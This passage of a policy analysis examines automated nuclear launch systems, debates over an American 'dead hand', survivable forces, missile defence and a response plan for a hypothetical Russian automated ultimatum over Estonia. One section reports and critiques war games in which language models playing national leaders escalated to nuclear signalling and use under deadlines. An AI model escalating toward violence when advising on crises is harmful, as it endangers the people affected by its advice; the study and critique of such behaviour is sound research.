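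Domestic laws on human control are most reliable in states where someone other than the ruler can enforce them, and those are the states that rivals have least reason to worry about. The United States has legislated on human control of its nuclear weapons, and an official who wanted to automate them would have to persuade Congress or deceive it. A similar law in North Korea would last only as long as Kim Jong Un wanted it to.

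Using the measures together would make cheating harder to conceal, because a cheating state would have to hide more equipment and silence more people. If four measures each had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a secret automated system in a given year, the chance that at least one would expose it that year would be about 34 percent. That is too low to rely on but might be high enough to worry a government that cares about its reputation.

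### A ban that nobody can verify

Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. A treaty could make that commitment in one article. Each party would promise not to build or switch on a system that can launch nuclear weapons without a human decision made after an attack begins, and not to threaten anyone with such a system. Inspectors could not confirm that the parties had not built or switched on such a system.

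Supporters can argue that a treaty would still make cheating riskier. In the earlier model of sanctions, with a 5 percent chance of detection and a 1 percent chance of false accusation (again invented), the penalty would have to be more than 25 times the benefit of automating. A treaty might increase the penalty, because every other party would have a legal grievance. It might also make detection more likely, because an engineer ordered to build the system would know it was illegal and might tell someone. If the chance of detection rose to 11 percent, a penalty a little over ten times the benefit would be enough.

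The ban would also constrain governments at home. Military lawyers would have grounds to object, legislators could refuse funding, and a leader tempted to automate during a crisis would first have to break the law or withdraw from the treaty. These obstacles exist mainly in democracies, so critics complain that the treaty would restrain only one side.

The treaty would be most useful against blackmail, because announcing an automated threat would be a breach even if the state making it was bluffing. A secret system for retaliating after a leader's death would be much harder to detect, but it is less of a threat to states that don't intend to attack.

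Opponents of a ban on automated launch can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and joined it, then violated it for years with a huge secret weapons programme. Governments that trusted a ban on automated launch in the same way might stop looking for signs of automation, or might wrongly think it safe to interfere with a rival's command links because they assumed a human was in charge.

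The objection that a pledge might restrain only one side is weaker. A country whose submarines can survive an attack gives up very little by renouncing automated launch, even if its rival cheats, because it can still retaliate. A government that expects to lose its leaders and most of its weapons in the first strike gives up more, and it is also the most likely to refuse the treaty or break it. Other states would have to offer it something else, such as limits on their own plans to attack its leadership.

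A treaty would be worth having if its members kept monitoring each other and prepared for violations. It would take years, and Perry World House warns that polarised politics in the democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could stop governments from ratifying or even negotiating such agreements. The three governments that met in Shenzhen could act sooner by publishing the Lima sentence as a joint commitment, with an added clause requiring the human decision to come after the warning. If Russia refused, the United States and China could still publish it. That would at least replace Bessent's interview with a text both had approved.

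## The proposal for an American dead hand and the alternative of survivable forces

The United States has promised to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons, but since 2019 two American defence analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that it may need a dead hand of its own. They fear that new Russian and Chinese weapons will leave the president too little time to order retaliation. The main alternative is to build forces and command links that survive a first strike, so that nobody has to decide in minutes.

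### The case for automating retaliation

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) begins with how new weapons have shortened warning times. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, but American leaders still expected to have time to detect an attack, choose a response and direct their forces.

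Lowther and McGiffin doubt that this will last. Hypersonic glide vehicles separate from a rocket and manoeuvre through the atmosphere at nearly 20 times the speed of sound, which hides their target until the last seconds. They quote a RAND engineer who says hypersonic cruise missiles might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low along winding routes, so radar may miss them, and an enemy could use them to disable the command system before a larger attack.

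Under the proposal, the president would approve a set of responses in advance, because he might be unable to decide after a warning of attack. Artificial intelligence would detect the attack, pick the response that fits and direct the forces. This system would choose how to retaliate, whereas Perimeter, in most accounts, only passes authority to duty officers.

Lowther and McGiffin list three other options. The United States could rebuild its forces to absorb a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, though that means accepting many American deaths. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming, which they admit is "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries' borders, so that the adversaries face the same danger and agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin say they care less about which option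 the United States picks than about getting it to face the problem.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks, 2024) describes the system in more detail. Soon after taking office, a president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the warning and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

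Lowther and McGiffin don't propose replacing the launch crews. But a crew can only check that an order carries valid codes, so it couldn't tell if the software had made a mistake.

### The critics and the authors' answers

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the proposal's premise. He points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over long distances than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives more warning, though it is harder to tell where it will land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, could hit a port but not the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Washington has been exposed to submarine-launched cruise missiles since the Cold War.

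O'Brien wants AI to help analyse intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear storage base in the Arctic and later in Cuba. Its analysts didn't connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis, and software might have done so at once. But he objects to letting software make the launch decision, because in a war the enemy would feed it false signals and attack the satellites that supply its data. Lowther and McGiffin concede that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but can't practise nuclear war that way. O'Brien adds that a Go player can always see where the pieces are.

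Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had misrepresented the proposal, since AI was one of four options. He thought they demanded perfection from machines while overlooking the mistakes people make under stress. He argued that nuclear safety has always depended on layers of checks and that an AI system would have them too. In the 2024 design, several programs of different types must agree before a warning goes forward, and a person steps in if they disagree.

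Such layers help only if they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three programs each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three will raise false alarms on the same day only once in a billion days. But if they use the same data, and something like the sunlight of 1983 or the training tape of 1979 triggers false alarms in all three on one day in 10,000, the system will fail about that often, however many programs its designers add. The programs are also most likely to disagree when the data are ambiguous, so people would still have to make the hardest decisions in a hurry.

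Choosing responses in advance also has a weakness. Attacks could differ in who launched them, their size, their targets, how certain the warning is and whether a war has already begun. If each of these five features had only four possible values, there would be 1,024 different attacks. A president who had studied 50 of them would leave the software to match any of the other 974 to the most similar of those 50. Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, but the software's choice of match could determine which cities are destroyed.

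### Counting the minutes

The president's decision time is a missile's flight time minus the time needed to detect and confirm the attack, send the order, and launch the weapons. The 2024 article puts it at less than 10 minutes. To see what automation could save, suppose that detecting and confirming the attack takes 12 minutes, and sending the order and launching takes 8. These two figures are invented, but if an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, they leave 10 minutes to decide, which is close to the article's estimate.

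The table compares this process with two faster ones. In the second row, better software cuts the warning time to 4 minutes. In the third, machines also replace the launch crews and cut the firing time to 2 minutes. A negative number means the weapons would launch too late.

| Minutes left for a decision | Land-based missile (30) | Submarine missile (15) | Hypersonic cruise missile (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
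| Slow warning, human crews | 10 | −5 | −14 |
| Fast warning, human crews | 18 | 3 | −6 |
| Fast warning, no crews | 24 | 9 | 0 |

Faster warning software would nearly double the president's time to respond to a land-based missile without taking the decision away from him. It would leave him three minutes to respond to a submarine missile, the case in which an automatic decision looks most useful. Even an instant decision by a computer would come too late against the six-minute missile, unless machines had also replaced the crews.

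But a missile with a six-minute flight time could not reach the American missile silos. At five times the speed of sound, it would travel roughly 550 kilometres, far enough to hit Washington from the Atlantic, but the silos in Montana, North Dakota and the area around Wyoming are much further from the sea. The weapons that worry Lowther and McGiffin most therefore mainly threaten the president. If he dies, someone else must be able to give the order, and faster software is only one way to arrange that.

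### What submarines change

Time pressure matters most for weapons that an attack could destroy. Suppose, in round numbers, that eight American submarines are at sea, each with 20 missiles that carry four warheads each. Those 640 warheads would survive an attack that destroyed every silo and bomber base, and 320 would remain even if the enemy also sank half the submarines. A president could wait a day to find out who had attacked, and with what, and still be able to retaliate.

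In its defence act for 2019, Congress ordered a study of how much time the president has to decide on using nuclear weapons. For *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 experts and tested their ideas in a workshop and two tabletop exercises. They agree that a country with survivable forces loses less by waiting out a large attack. They still advise the United States to keep the ability to launch promptly, for three reasons.

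One reason to launch quickly is to use weapons before the enemy destroys them, but submarines largely remove that need. Another is to restore deterrence after an adversary has used a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, though in that case the pressure would build over hours or days. The third is to destroy enemy weapons before they are fired. This could still require a decision in minutes, however many submarines survive. Chambers and colleagues think such an attack on Russia or China could not reliably prevent serious retaliation, so it would rarely be worth the risk.

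Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans. Prompt retaliation would not save the people targeted in the first wave, because it can't stop warheads already in flight. It might save others by destroying weapons the enemy had held back, but that would not require a computer to decide in seconds.

The number of surviving weapons also matters more than it did in the Cold War. In *The Three-Body Problem*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Edelman (2026) argues that the United States must now deter Russia and China at once, so it needs a reserve after retaliating against one of them. If a president used 400 of the 640 warheads against Russia, 240 would be left to deter China.

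The physicist Frank von Hippel believes that delays in replacing America's land-based missiles offer a rare opportunity to reduce the danger of accidental nuclear war. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, accuses him of serious errors about policy, strategy and operations. Chambers and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution, arguing that if the United States renounced prompt launch, adversaries would know they need not fear it. But the United States doesn't have to announce its choice. According to Hays, it deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions or after the whole attack. A president can therefore keep the option of launching promptly and still plan to wait.

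Waiting works only if somebody with authority survives and can reach the submarines. Navy E-6B aircraft trail long antennas to send orders to submerged submarines. If the ground control centres are destroyed, the aircraft's crew can also launch land-based missiles, and a senior officer on board can direct nuclear operations under classified rules for passing on authority.

O'Brien suggests that submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", like the sealed instructions that British prime ministers write for submarine captains. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines have such orders. A letter would guarantee retaliation without automation, but a captain might wrongly conclude from radio silence that his government had been destroyed.

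### Rebuilding the American command system

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin put the cost of American nuclear modernisation at $494 billion over a decade. Edelman puts it at $946 billion for the next decade. Most public attention goes to the new bombers, submarines and missiles, but many parts of the command system are years past their intended life. Hays and Edelman describe the planned replacements and the remaining weak points.

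| Part of the system | Planned change | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning satellites | New infrared satellites, with many smaller ones in several orbits | The current few are easy targets, and the smaller ones lack nuclear certification |
| Warning radars | Better sensitivity and protection against hacking | Poor coverage to the south since radars in Texas and Georgia closed |
| Secure communications satellites | Replacement by the 2030s | Conventional forces use the current ones too, so an enemy might attack them in a non-nuclear war |
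| Airborne command posts | New aircraft to replace the E-4B, based on an old Boeing 747 | They need air bases and refuelling |
| Ground command centres | New software and cyber defences | Many are near Washington or Colorado Springs, at sites that adversaries know |
| Sensors that detect nuclear explosions | Upgrades are behind schedule | They ride mainly on GPS satellites and get little priority |

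The gap in radar coverage became more worrying in 2021, when China tested a weapon that can approach from the south by traveling part of the way around the Earth. The neglect of the explosion sensors may harm a strategy of waiting more than the radar gap does, because a president who waits for proof of a nuclear attack needs to know where weapons have gone off and how large they were. Chambers and colleagues list better assessment after an attack among their main recommendations.

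A clear line of succession costs much less than satellites. Edelman wants senior officials to be fully briefed on the plans for keeping the government running and to practise them regularly. He would also publicise the exercises so that Russia and China know that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. He finds that during the Cold War the United States repaired its command system mainly after a scare, and that officials made the most progress when presidents and their deputies took part in exercises.

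Lowther and McGiffin similarly complain that the president has to decide in a few minutes without ever having rehearsed. Their manual mode and the handbook that Chambers and colleagues propose for the start of a crisis with a nuclear-armed state would both help with this, and neither needs the automatic mode. O'Brien makes an even simpler suggestion, which is to restore mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One so that a president in flight has more hours to decide.

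### What American law requires

Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the American pledge of 2022, telling senators that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions.

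The automatic mode would clearly go against the spirit of both. But section 1638 is a statement of policy about what "should" happen, and it has the same loophole as the Lima statement: a lawyer could argue that switching the system on was the president's decision. The crews would still turn their keys, which might count as a positive human action.

Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The wording of the law therefore matters more, because few other people could stop a president who wanted to delegate the decision to software. Congress could close the loophole by requiring a person with legal authority to make the decision after the warning. The rule would also have to cover successors and the officer in the aircraft, or it would block the retaliation it is supposed to keep under human control.

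### Threats over an ally's territory

Schwartz and Horowitz call stronger second-strike forces the "surest way" for nuclear-armed states to avoid being trapped by automated threats. The claim is convincing when the threat is a direct attack. It is also convincing about a state's own motives for automating retaliation, since the United States has little use for a dead hand if its submarines can retaliate after Washington is destroyed.

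The claim is much weaker when the threat concerns an ally. In the Estonia experiment, automating Russia's threat made British MPs less willing to cross Putin's line even though Britain has nuclear weapons. The prospect of retaliation can deter a leader from switching on an automated launch system, but it can't restrain the system once it is set to fire.

Suppose that a coercer would gain 1 unit if its target gave way, and would lose 20 units if the machine fired and NATO retaliated. Let y be the chance that the target gives way and r the chance of retaliation if it doesn't. Assuming that the machine always fires when the target defies it, switching it on pays only if

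y > 20r(1 − y).

If retaliation is certain, the coercer needs to be more than 95 percent sure that its target will yield. If it sees only a 10 percent chance that NATO would answer a single warhead with nuclear weapons of its own, 67 percent is enough. More submarines do little to change the chance of retaliation (r), which depends on whether the allies would risk their own cities for Estonia. NATO can more directly lower the chance that the target yields (y) by stationing enough conventional forces in Estonia to stop an invasion before the coercer seizes territory it could protect with a nuclear threat.

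### How missile defence can feed a rival's fear

Measures that make one country feel safe can frighten another into automating its nuclear command, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Submarines and airborne command posts cause little alarm because they mainly help a country survive an attack. Precise weapons that could destroy a rival's missiles or leaders are more threatening, especially when combined with defences that could stop any surviving missiles.

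Golden Dome, the missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, has made this problem more urgent. The United States built its earlier homeland missile defences mainly to stop a small attack from a country like North Korea. Trump wants the new shield to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well, partly with interceptors in orbit.

Suppose a rival has 600 warheads and the shield can stop 50. If the rival strikes first, 550 get through, so the shield hardly protects anyone. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the rival's weapons, only 60 are left to retaliate, and 10 get through. A rival that believes 30 warheads must get through to deter an attack would have enough without the shield but too few with it.

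The rival could respond by building more warheads or hiding them better. It could also plan to launch on warning, since 550 of its warheads would arrive if launched before the attack landed. None of these responses requires automating the decision to launch. Automation becomes attractive when the rival also expects to lose its leaders before they can give the order, so the threat of strikes on leaders is a more direct cause of automation than missile defence.

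There is some evidence for both effects. O'Brien argues that Russia built its new missiles because it feared that American precision weapons and missile defences would together make a first strike possible. Lowther and McGiffin then cited those missiles as a reason for an American dead hand.

Their option of placing missiles near an adversary's border has a mixed record too. They credit such pressure with producing the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. But the American missiles included the Pershing II, which had fed the Soviet fear of decapitation.

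Supporters of missile defence can reply that the rival's fear is exaggerated, since Chambers and colleagues doubt that the United States could disarm Russia or China. A shield might also stop an accidental launch or a small North Korean attack. It could reduce the pressure to decide quickly, because a president who expects to stop the first few missiles has less reason to fire at once. A defence with a 90 percent chance of stopping a single warhead would greatly weaken a threat like Putin's in the Estonia scenario. But that defence would have to be in Europe, while Golden Dome is a shield for the United States, and Russia could fire more missiles.

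The danger exists even if Moscow and Beijing are wrong about American capabilities, because they will plan for the worst. Chambers and colleagues themselves say that in extreme circumstances the United States might attack part of the Russian or Chinese nuclear force before it could be used, and Russian and Chinese planners have access to that statement.

Washington could get much of the benefit with less of the danger by defending allied cities, air bases and command posts with shorter-range interceptors that could not cover the whole country. It could also offer to limit the number of interceptors in orbit if Russia and China limited the weapons that threaten American leaders and satellites. The shield's supporters would object that this leaves most Americans exposed to a large attack, but the shield would too, since 550 of 600 warheads would get through it on the figures above.

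## War games and a response plan for an automated ultimatum

A government facing an automated threat would have to make decisions that no government has made. It could prepare with war games, in which people play the leaders in an invented crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to use such games to write a playbook for automated nuclear threats. Earlier games on related crises suggest some of what a playbook for a Russian ultimatum over Estonia should contain.

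### Players who feared for their nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a war game to test how cyber threats to nuclear command affect a crisis. Over about two years, 580 people in 115 teams played the game at places such as the US Naval War College and Stanford University. About 71 percent of the players were American, and 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise.

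Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first round the neighbour took over a border region. In the second it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to have a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, to be told that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, both, or neither.

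No team used nuclear weapons in the first round. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Teams that were vulnerable to the cyber weapon but didn't have it tended to become more cautious, because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work.

But some vulnerable teams looked for ways to retaliate without their normal command system. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and intended to tell the neighbour. A vulnerable team with no cyber weapon wanted to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the state suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Including defeat in the war would have made this a threat meant to decide a conventional conflict, much like Putin's in the British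 surveys.

Schneider and colleagues write that "many" teams turned to predelegation or automation, but they don't give a number in their article. The games are good evidence that people under this kind of pressure think of these options. They are poor evidence of how often a real government would adopt them, because no opponent responded to the teams' plans, allies had no explicit role in the scenario, and the cyber weapon was more powerful than a real one would probably be.

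The popularity of the cyber weapon matters more for planning. In the second round, 82 percent of the teams that had the weapon and were not vulnerable used it, as did 92 percent of the teams that had it and were vulnerable. Over 30 percent of the teams without one still included one in their plans. Many players thought it was less likely to escalate the crisis than other kinds of attack. In the first hours after a Russian automated ultimatum, someone would probably propose hacking the launch system.

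### Games about autonomous weapons, Taiwan and Ukraine

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study that included a war game, examines how AI and autonomous systems affect deterrence. Wong and colleagues recommend checking whether new systems, or new ways of using them, could escalate a conflict. They also suggest learning from past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly forces or civilians, and call for more games at the strategic level. The study covers military machines in general, so it is only an indirect guide to automated nuclear launch.

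*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) reports on 15 war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese teams faced a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. American diplomacy did much more than nuclear brinkmanship to dissuade them from gambling with nuclear weapons. A Russian leader losing in Estonia might be in a similar position, so NATO should offer him a way to stop and survive politically.

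The Biden administration simulated Russian ultimatums during the war in Ukraine. In one simulation, according to a New York Times report that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, Moscow demanded that the West halt all military support for the Ukrainians. At one point American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Schwartz and Horowitz don't say who took part in the simulation or what they decided, so it shows that Washington took such a demand seriously but doesn't provide a tested response.

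An ultimatum over Estonia would raise questions of deterrence, escalation and alliance politics, so NATO can't prepare for one simply by adding a nuclear threat to an exercise about an air war. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns that games built to simulate combat are a poor way to study these subjects, because political questions require different information.

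### Language models as leaders

The most publicised recent games had no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

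Many news reports claimed that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Payne's paper gives that percentage for two different things. It first says that both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 percent of games. It later gives 95 percent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons for battlefield purposes.

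The figure of 95 percent for nuclear signalling is sound. The 21 games had 42 leaders' seats, and each of the three models filled 14. Claude and Gemini made nuclear signals in all 14 of their seats and GPT-5.2 in 13, so both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games.

The figure for tactical use is less well supported. Payne's breakdown by model implies that the leaders in 32 of the 42 seats, about 76 percent, reached the level he labels tactical use. Those leaders could have been spread across 20 of the 21 games, but the breakdown doesn't prove it. His category also includes every higher action on the list, two of which are only threats or preparations to attack cities, so some of the 20 games may have involved no nuclear explosion. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports at least one detonation in 20 of 21 matches, which this evidence doesn't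 establish. King's College London's own press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling in its headline and to both signalling and tactical use in its text.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a threat against cities counted fully only after someone had reached the level of tactical use. In one scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". The program randomly made some nuclear-level actions more extreme to simulate accidents. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

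A later article in War on the Rocks suggests that the instructions given to models strongly affect whether they use nuclear weapons. In the game it describes, the models found ways out of the crisis even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons once the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games played by language models provide data about the models, not about human leaders. They suspect that models escalate partly because their training text contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. A war game that Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran with 107 national security experts supports Panda and Reddie's caution. Payne summarises that work as finding that language models were significantly more aggressive than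 the humans.

NATO therefore can't use Payne's results to predict what Putin would do, or how a system like Perimeter would behave, since such a system would probably follow fixed rules. The results are more useful as a warning about software that advises governments. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because it usually held back, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75 percent. Different scenarios had different deadlines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But an ultimatum puts leaders under this kind of time pressure. Payne also told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that strategists already use these models in decision support. Governments should test any such adviser with and without a deadline before they need its advice.

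### A Russian ultimatum over Estonia

Suppose the crisis in the British surveys actually happened. Russian troops are in Estonia, and a computer is set to fire a nuclear weapon at a European country if it detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. NATO's members would have to make seven decisions, and published proposals cover only some of them.

| Decision | Published proposal | Inference |
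|---|---|---|
| Is the system real and switched on? | Weigh intelligence and Russia's situation (Schwartz and Horowitz) | Estimate existence, activation and reliability separately |
| What would trigger it? | None known | Assume a broad trigger until Russia clarifies |
| What can NATO still do? | None known | Start with ground and naval forces |
| Who speaks to Moscow? | Existing hotlines and incident agreements | Send one agreed list of questions |
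| What do allies hear? | A NATO playbook (Schwartz and Horowitz) | Put all flights and missile launches under one command |
| How can forces protect themselves? | Harder-to-disable command networks (Schneider and colleagues) | Disperse slowly, away from Russia |
| How can NATO get the system switched off? | None known | Ask for a shutdown before any lasting concession |

### Estimating the danger

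Leaders will want to know whether Putin is bluffing about the automated system, but he could order a strike himself even if he is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that Russia has built the system, an 80 percent chance that it is on if it exists, and an 80 percent chance that it would then fire as announced. The chance that it would fire if NATO crossed the line is about 19 percent. If there is also a 15 percent chance that Putin would order a strike when the system didn't fire, the total chance of a strike is about 31 percent. Proof that no system exists would only halve the danger, and would reduce it by less if the humiliation of being exposed made Putin more willing to fire.

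Analysts could get some evidence from flights that have already taken place. NATO fighters would probably have been in the air near the Baltic when Putin spoke. If the system was on and reacted to any deployment of strike aircraft, it should have fired. On the numbers above, there was a 24 percent chance that the system existed and was on. If an active system had an even chance of not detecting those flights or not responding to them, the lack of a launch lowers that estimate to about 14 percent. Nobody should send another aircraft as a test, because if the system is on, it could destroy a city.

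### Finding room outside the trigger

The machine's instructions may differ from Putin's announcement. The announcement mentions strike aircraft, but a computer can react only to what its sensors detect, and a radar may not distinguish a fighter on patrol from one on its way to bomb Estonia. "Deployment" could also mean taking off, moving to a base in Poland or entering Estonian airspace. NATO should assume the broadest reading at first, then look for what it can still do under that reading.

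| Action | Relation to the announced trigger | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and supplies for Estonia | Outside | Putin could add them later |
| Troops moving by road, rail and sea | Outside | They would lack air cover |
| Naval mines and patrols | Outside | Warships carry missiles |
| Armed drones | Unclear | Software may classify them as strike aircraft |
| Ground-based air defence | Unclear | Interceptors are also missiles |
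| Fighter patrols outside Estonia | Unclear | Radar can't show what they intend to do |
| Air or missile strikes on Russian troops | Inside | None |

The hardest case is air defence. If NATO switched off its interceptors to obey the broadest reading of the ultimatum, Russian aircraft could attack the troops NATO had sent by road. Political leaders, not local commanders, should decide whether to take that risk, and they should ask Moscow about air defence first.

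### Messages to Moscow and to allies

The American president should speak to Putin over the leaders' hotline, while military chiefs use their own. Both should ask what data would cause a launch, whether interceptors and patrols count, who can switch the system off, and whether that person could stop a launch after a stray aircraft crossed the line. Russia has a reason to answer, because NATO can't obey a rule it doesn't understand, and Russia would gain nothing from a launch after NATO had complied. The president and the chiefs should add that asking about the trigger doesn't mean accepting it.

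Washington could also ask Beijing to remind Putin of the principle of human control that Xi accepted in Lima. China may not want to embarrass Russia in public, but it could remind him privately.

Allies need to know early on that any one of them could set off the system, because a machine looking for NATO aircraft would react the same way to a British, Polish or Finnish one. NATO should therefore put all military flights and missile launches near Russia under its supreme commander in Europe, with narrow exceptions for self-defence. Governments won't like giving up control of their own aircraft during a war, but otherwise one of them could decide for the whole alliance whether to risk setting off the system.

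Estonia's government must take part in every discussion of concessions, since the territory is Estonian.

### Protecting forces without seeming to attack

Air commanders will want to scatter their aircraft before a nuclear weapon can hit their bases. But dozens of fighters taking off together could look like the start of an attack, and might count as a deployment. Commanders could first send crews, fuel and spare parts to other airfields by road. After NATO has told Moscow about the move, the aircraft could follow in small groups, flying away from Russia. Advance notice would help Russia find the aircraft again, so commanders may refuse to give exact destinations.

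Britain always keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so it doesn't have to rush its nuclear forces into action to make sure they can retaliate. American bombers should stay away from forward bases unless leaders decide to send a signal.

### Asking for the system to be switched off

From the first conversation, NATO should ask Putin to shut the system down and offer something reversible in return, such as a pause in reinforcements. Putin would have to announce that the system is off and name the officer responsible for keeping it off. He could also send mobile missiles back to their garrisons and let inspectors watch technicians disconnect the declared launch equipment. None of this would rule out a second system or a quick software change.

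A better test would make Russia share the risk if it lied about the shutdown. After Russia announced the shutdown, NATO could ask it to agree in advance to a NATO flight that would previously have triggered the system. If the system still fired, NATO might retaliate, so by agreeing, Russia would be risking its own cities on the shutdown being real. The test would show little about the following day, because Russia could switch the system back on as soon as the aircraft landed.

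### Five ways to respond

Standing firm means defending Estonia with aircraft and missiles as planned. The best argument for it is that if the threat worked once, Russia could use it again against Latvia or Poland, whether or not the machine existed. Standing firm would also deny other governments a reason to copy Russia. But if the system is real, NATO's first effective air strike could trigger it to destroy a European city, and negotiation could not stop it.

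Acting below the trigger would mean fighting with troops, ships and supplies but without strike aircraft or missiles. Its great advantage is that it returns the decision to Putin. To stop a convoy that doesn't set off his machine, he would have to make a new threat and carry it out himself, and that threat would be less credible than the automated one. He could also change the software to widen the trigger, but each change would make the first ultimatum look less final. The drawback is that soldiers would fight without air support and might lose Estonia anyway.

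Delay gives NATO time to question Moscow, find sources and agree on a plan. It also lets Russian troops dig in and leaves the system on. If the system had a 0.1 percent chance of firing by mistake each day, a month of waiting would carry a risk of about 3 percent. At 1 percent a day, the risk would be about 26 percent. NATO should therefore privately set a date to reconsider waiting, since a public deadline could push Moscow into acting first.

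Conceding on terms could save a city if NATO cannot defend Estonia without crossing the line and has strong evidence that the system is real. NATO might accept a ceasefire that leaves Russian troops in place for now, in return for Russia shutting down the system, but refuse to recognise any annexation. Estonians would still be living under occupation, and every nuclear-armed state would have seen Russia gain territory by automating its nuclear threat. Since nobody could fully verify the shutdown, Russia might also keep the system to back its next demand.

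Under the earlier estimates, the case for attacking the launch system with missiles or malware is weak. A successful attack would remove the threat without any concession, and a leader whose intelligence agencies had located every part of the system might feel obliged to try before a malfunction killed millions. But suppose the attack had a 90 percent chance of disabling an active system and raised the chance of Putin ordering a nuclear strike from 15 to 30 percent. The total risk would be about 31 percent, the same as from crossing the line. If evidence from earlier flights had cut the chance that the system was active to 14 percent, the risk from crossing the line would fall to 24 percent, while the risk from attacking would stay at about 31 percent.

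Those numbers are invented, but attacking nuclear command would be dangerous even if no automated system existed, because Russian doctrine lists such attacks among the grounds for nuclear use. Schneider and colleagues also found that players trusted their cyber weapons too much, which is a good reason to be sceptical of anyone who promises a 90 percent success rate.

NATO's best first move is probably to keep defending Estonia with actions that stay below the trigger, while holding back air strikes for a short time. It could use that time to learn whether the threat is real. If the evidence for the machine weakened, or the troops in Estonia were about to lose, leaders would have to choose between crossing the trigger threshold and negotiating. That choice depends on how much they value Estonia's freedom and the alliance, which no estimate of the machine can settle. NATO should not attack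 the launch system unless a launch already appears to be under way.

### What to prepare in peacetime

Governments should decide before a crisis who has authority for what. They need a named person who can ground flights across the alliance, and a deputy in case that person is dead or out of contact. Cyber units should know that only heads of government can approve operations against Russian nuclear command, since the games suggest pressure to use cyber weapons will be strong.

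Officials can draft several messages now and fill in the details later:

- questions for Moscow about the trigger, the switch and the officer in charge;
- an explanation for an aircraft or missile that crosses the line by accident;
- a notice that aircraft are dispersing and are not attacking;
- a statement to allies that separates what intelligence services know from what they suspect;
- a public refusal to accept the ultimatum that doesn't promise an air strike by a certain date.

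NATO normally decides by consensus, which could take longer than the crisis allows. Members could agree beforehand that some cautious steps, such as common control of flights, take effect as soon as one ally reports an automated threat. They should also plan for disagreement, because Article 5 lets each member decide what help it considers necessary. A few countries might act while others refuse, and those that refuse could still be targets.

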